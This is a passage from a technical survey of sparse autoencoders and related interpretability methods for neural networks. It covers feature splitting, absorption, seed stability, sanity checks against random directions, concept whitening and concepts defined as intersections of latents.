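In 2023, teams led by Bricken and by Huben trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found latents for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 33.5 million latents. Some latents appeared to respond to deception or to security flaws in code, and setting chosen latents to high or low values changed the model's outputs in the expected way. Shi and colleagues point out that these interventions were selected successes and that the strength of each was tuned by hand.

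Broader comparisons give some support. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests, latents detect concepts better than neurons and principal components do, and they are easier to explain in words. They also separate labelled classes better than residual-stream neurons, although many still blend the senses of an ambiguous word. Autoencoders trained on a chess network, where the correct features can be read off the board, did much better than those trained on a network with random weights.

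The description is only approximate. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents reproduced at least 65% of the variance in activations. What the latents miss can matter, because Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing these errors from their account of a model's residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance. Training one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B takes about 12 hours on a single high-end processor, and training more than 400 for the Gemma 2 family took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

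Latents do less well when the concept is known in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts and found that probes and directions fitted to labelled examples detected the concepts better than latents did. On a steering scale from 0 to 2, the difference between average activations with and without a concept scored 0.24 on average, latents scored 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later obtained much better steering by using labels to choose the latents, so part of the problem was finding the right ones. Latents may still help people discover concepts they had not thought to look for, but these comparisons do not measure that.

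### Splitting and absorption

The third set of directions for beds and lamps shows how extra latents can lower the loss. Makelov and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. An autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best one with two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. A large autoencoder can therefore split a concept into many pieces even if the data contain no finer structure. In GPT-2, the same team found that a single yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread across at least ten latents with no recognisable meaning of their own.

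Chanin and colleagues (2025) described a related fault, which they called absorption. Suppose that a model stores "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions, both at strength 1. With one latent for each direction, the word "short" activates both, for a penalty of 2. If the "short" latent points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the word's activations by itself, for a penalty of 1.41. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate for "short", but its strongest examples look perfect because it still activates for other words that start with S.

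In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words beginning with S well but did not activate on "short", while another latent did. Ablating the second latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 units. Ablating any other latent changed it by at most 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the second latent. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first letters.

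Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring because a latent that looks like a reliable detector can miss the specific cases that have their own latents. Very small autoencoders have the opposite problem of merging concepts that often occur together, so choosing a size means trading one error for the other.

### Different sizes and different seeds

If latents were the network's basic units, a larger autoencoder would find the same ones as a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2. Adding some latents from a large autoencoder to a small one lowered its error by about 10%, so those latents did carry information that the small one had missed. But others seemed to be combinations of simpler pieces. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that the first had learned. Its 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance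 in those directions, using about four latents for each direction. This suggests that many latents are not basic units, although it doesn't show that the simpler pieces are the ones GPT-2 uses.

Studies differ on how much an autoencoder's features change when only the random seed changes. Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A match that close is very unlikely by chance in a layer of GPT-2's width, but the two directions can still be 45 degrees apart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), however, reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. In tests by Bağcı and colleagues, DUNE's subunits had an average similarity of 91.7% between runs, compared with 86.9% for the most consistent autoencoder, but the test was easier for DUNE because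 it has no random starting values.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of autoencoders. In their experiments, the latents that reappeared in independent runs carried most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and the model's predictions. The unstable latents had weak effects, mostly responded to rare surface features of the text, and lay within a subspace that reappeared across runs. It's as if one run found "bed" and "lamp" while another found two mixtures of them in the same plane. The network would then determine the plane but not the choice of axes within it. This defence therefore applies to groups of latents and doesn't support the claim that every latent is a natural unit.

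### Autoencoders held near random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether good test scores show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features.

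When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong directions.

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts restricted. One version kept every latent's direction close to its random starting value, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Another fixed the directions completely. A third fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each latent. The last row of the table gives scores on RAVEL, the test of changing one fact about a city without changing others:

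| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Keeping the directions near random also barely lowered a language model's score for predicting a latent's activity from a description, from 0.90 to 0.88. For detecting a concept with a single latent, the trained version and the version with fixed directions both scored 0.70, and the version with a fixed encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

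The "near random" version could still learn a good deal about the concepts, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, and turning it 37 degrees towards the concept raises that to about 0.6. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on both tests in the table.

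The tests also depend on different parts of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when a latent activates, so we learn little about how well descriptions predict that activity by restricting only the directions. Fixing the encoder is the more relevant control, and with it only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Other results favour trained autoencoders too. Shi and colleagues report that the trained version's lead widened to between 3% and 8% when they used five latents instead of one to detect a concept. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to control how GPT-2 identifies a person in a sentence, and found that fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

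These replies do not answer the main criticism, because several standard scores hardly distinguish learned directions from heavily restricted ones. RAVEL was informative only in the layer shown above. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama-3-8B, trained and restricted versions both scored near 0.5, which is roughly the score for making no edit.

### Training the axes to match labelled concepts

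Labels can settle the choice of axes where sparsity does not. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, add a module to an image network that aligns chosen axes with labelled concepts while the network trains. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the layer's average activations, μ.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by a matrix *W* with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the neurons. Each axis now has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.
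3. Rotate the axes to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top W(x - \mu),$$

where $X_j$ contains the activations for $n_j$ examples of concept *j*, and $q_j$ is the axis reserved for that concept. The axes must stay perpendicular.

Whitening alone does not determine the rotation, because the axes stay uncorrelated however they are rotated. The module then uses the labelled examples to choose one rotation. These examples can come from a separate collection, so the pictures for the main task need no concept labels. The module replaces an existing normalisation step, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy similar to the original network's after at most one more pass through the training data.

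In a layer of 512 neurons, labels for ten concepts determine only ten axes and leave the other 502 free to rotate among themselves. An aligned axis can also represent something simpler than its label. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis picked out warm colours. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat this as a discovery about how the network builds up complex concepts, but it also means that an axis's label is not reliable evidence of what the axis represents.

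Correlated concepts cause a further difficulty, because two uncorrelated axes can't both match them exactly. In the earlier example with 100 photographs, beards and neckties have a correlation of 0.5. If the layer initially stores them in separate neurons, the module's whitening and rotation mix them, producing a "beard" axis equal to 1.12 times the beard signal minus 0.30 times the necktie signal, in standardised units. Adding a necktie would therefore lower the "beard" reading by about a quarter as much as adding a beard raises it.

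### Concepts as intersections of several regions

All three approaches aim for one unit per concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a concept to match a group of units that are all active at once. It defines a concept as a set of inputs. Each latent of an autoencoder with ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a group of latents is active together where those sides intersect.

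The four animals at the corners of a square illustrate this. No flat boundary separates the striped animals from the others, but two latents can do so together:

| Animal | Activations (*x*, *y*) | ReLU(*x* − *y* + 1) | ReLU(*y* − *x* + 1) | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | 3 | 0 | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | 0 | 3 | no |

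The first latent activates for three animals and most strongly for the lion. Anyone who labelled it by its strongest input would call it a lion detector, but it helps define "stripes" by excluding cows. A unit that looks polysemantic, or has a misleading label, can still help define a concept precisely.

Zhang and colleagues prove when latents can separate a concept from all other inputs. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. A single latent can separate a concept only if the concept's convex hull and that of all other inputs do not meet. A group of latents requires only that no other input lie inside the concept's hull or arbitrarily close to it. If a plain horse were at (0, 0), halfway between the tiger and the zebra, no group of latents could include both striped animals and exclude the horse.

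Grouping neurons also allows many more possible descriptions. Sixty-four neurons can form 43,744 groups of up to three, compared with 64 groups of one. The scene classifier's "skyscraper" neurons, for example, gave fewer false alarms as a group than alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on embeddings of pictures in ten classes and of restaurant and business reviews with five star ratings. They measured success with F1, which is 1 if a group of latents activates for all examples of a concept and nothing else. In one ReLU autoencoder, using five latents instead of one raised F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star reviews, three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. In ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts did best with more than one latent. But across both ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, 12 of the 15 achieved their highest score with a single Top-K latent.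 A Top-K latent activates only if it is among the *k* largest, so the region where it activates can already have several boundaries.

They also examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, using words grouped by first letter. For each letter, they chose the latent whose region was the smallest to cover at least 70% of that letter's words. Only 5% of these regions closely matched the letter. The region for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox", as if the latent represented a "b" near the start of a word.

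This suggests another explanation of absorption. When a specific latent activated on words that a letter's latent missed, about half of all the words that activated it did not begin with that letter. In one autoencoder, the latent for "s" missed 682 words, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also activated on "estanding". The two latents may represent the model's own concepts, which overlap and only partly match the letters. If so, calling the missed words errors assumes that the human categories are the correct ones.

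Some intersections can look meaningful by chance, because an autoencoder with 16,000 latents has more than 100 million possible pairs. About 31% of the intersections that Zhang and colleagues examined fitted a describable rule well. One, between a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for sorting verbs, matched "add", "insert" and "delete". Others had no apparent meaning, even though their latents were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Testing a rule on new examples helps only if they are varied enough. A rule describing the region for "b" scored 0.93 on unseen words from the same test, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.
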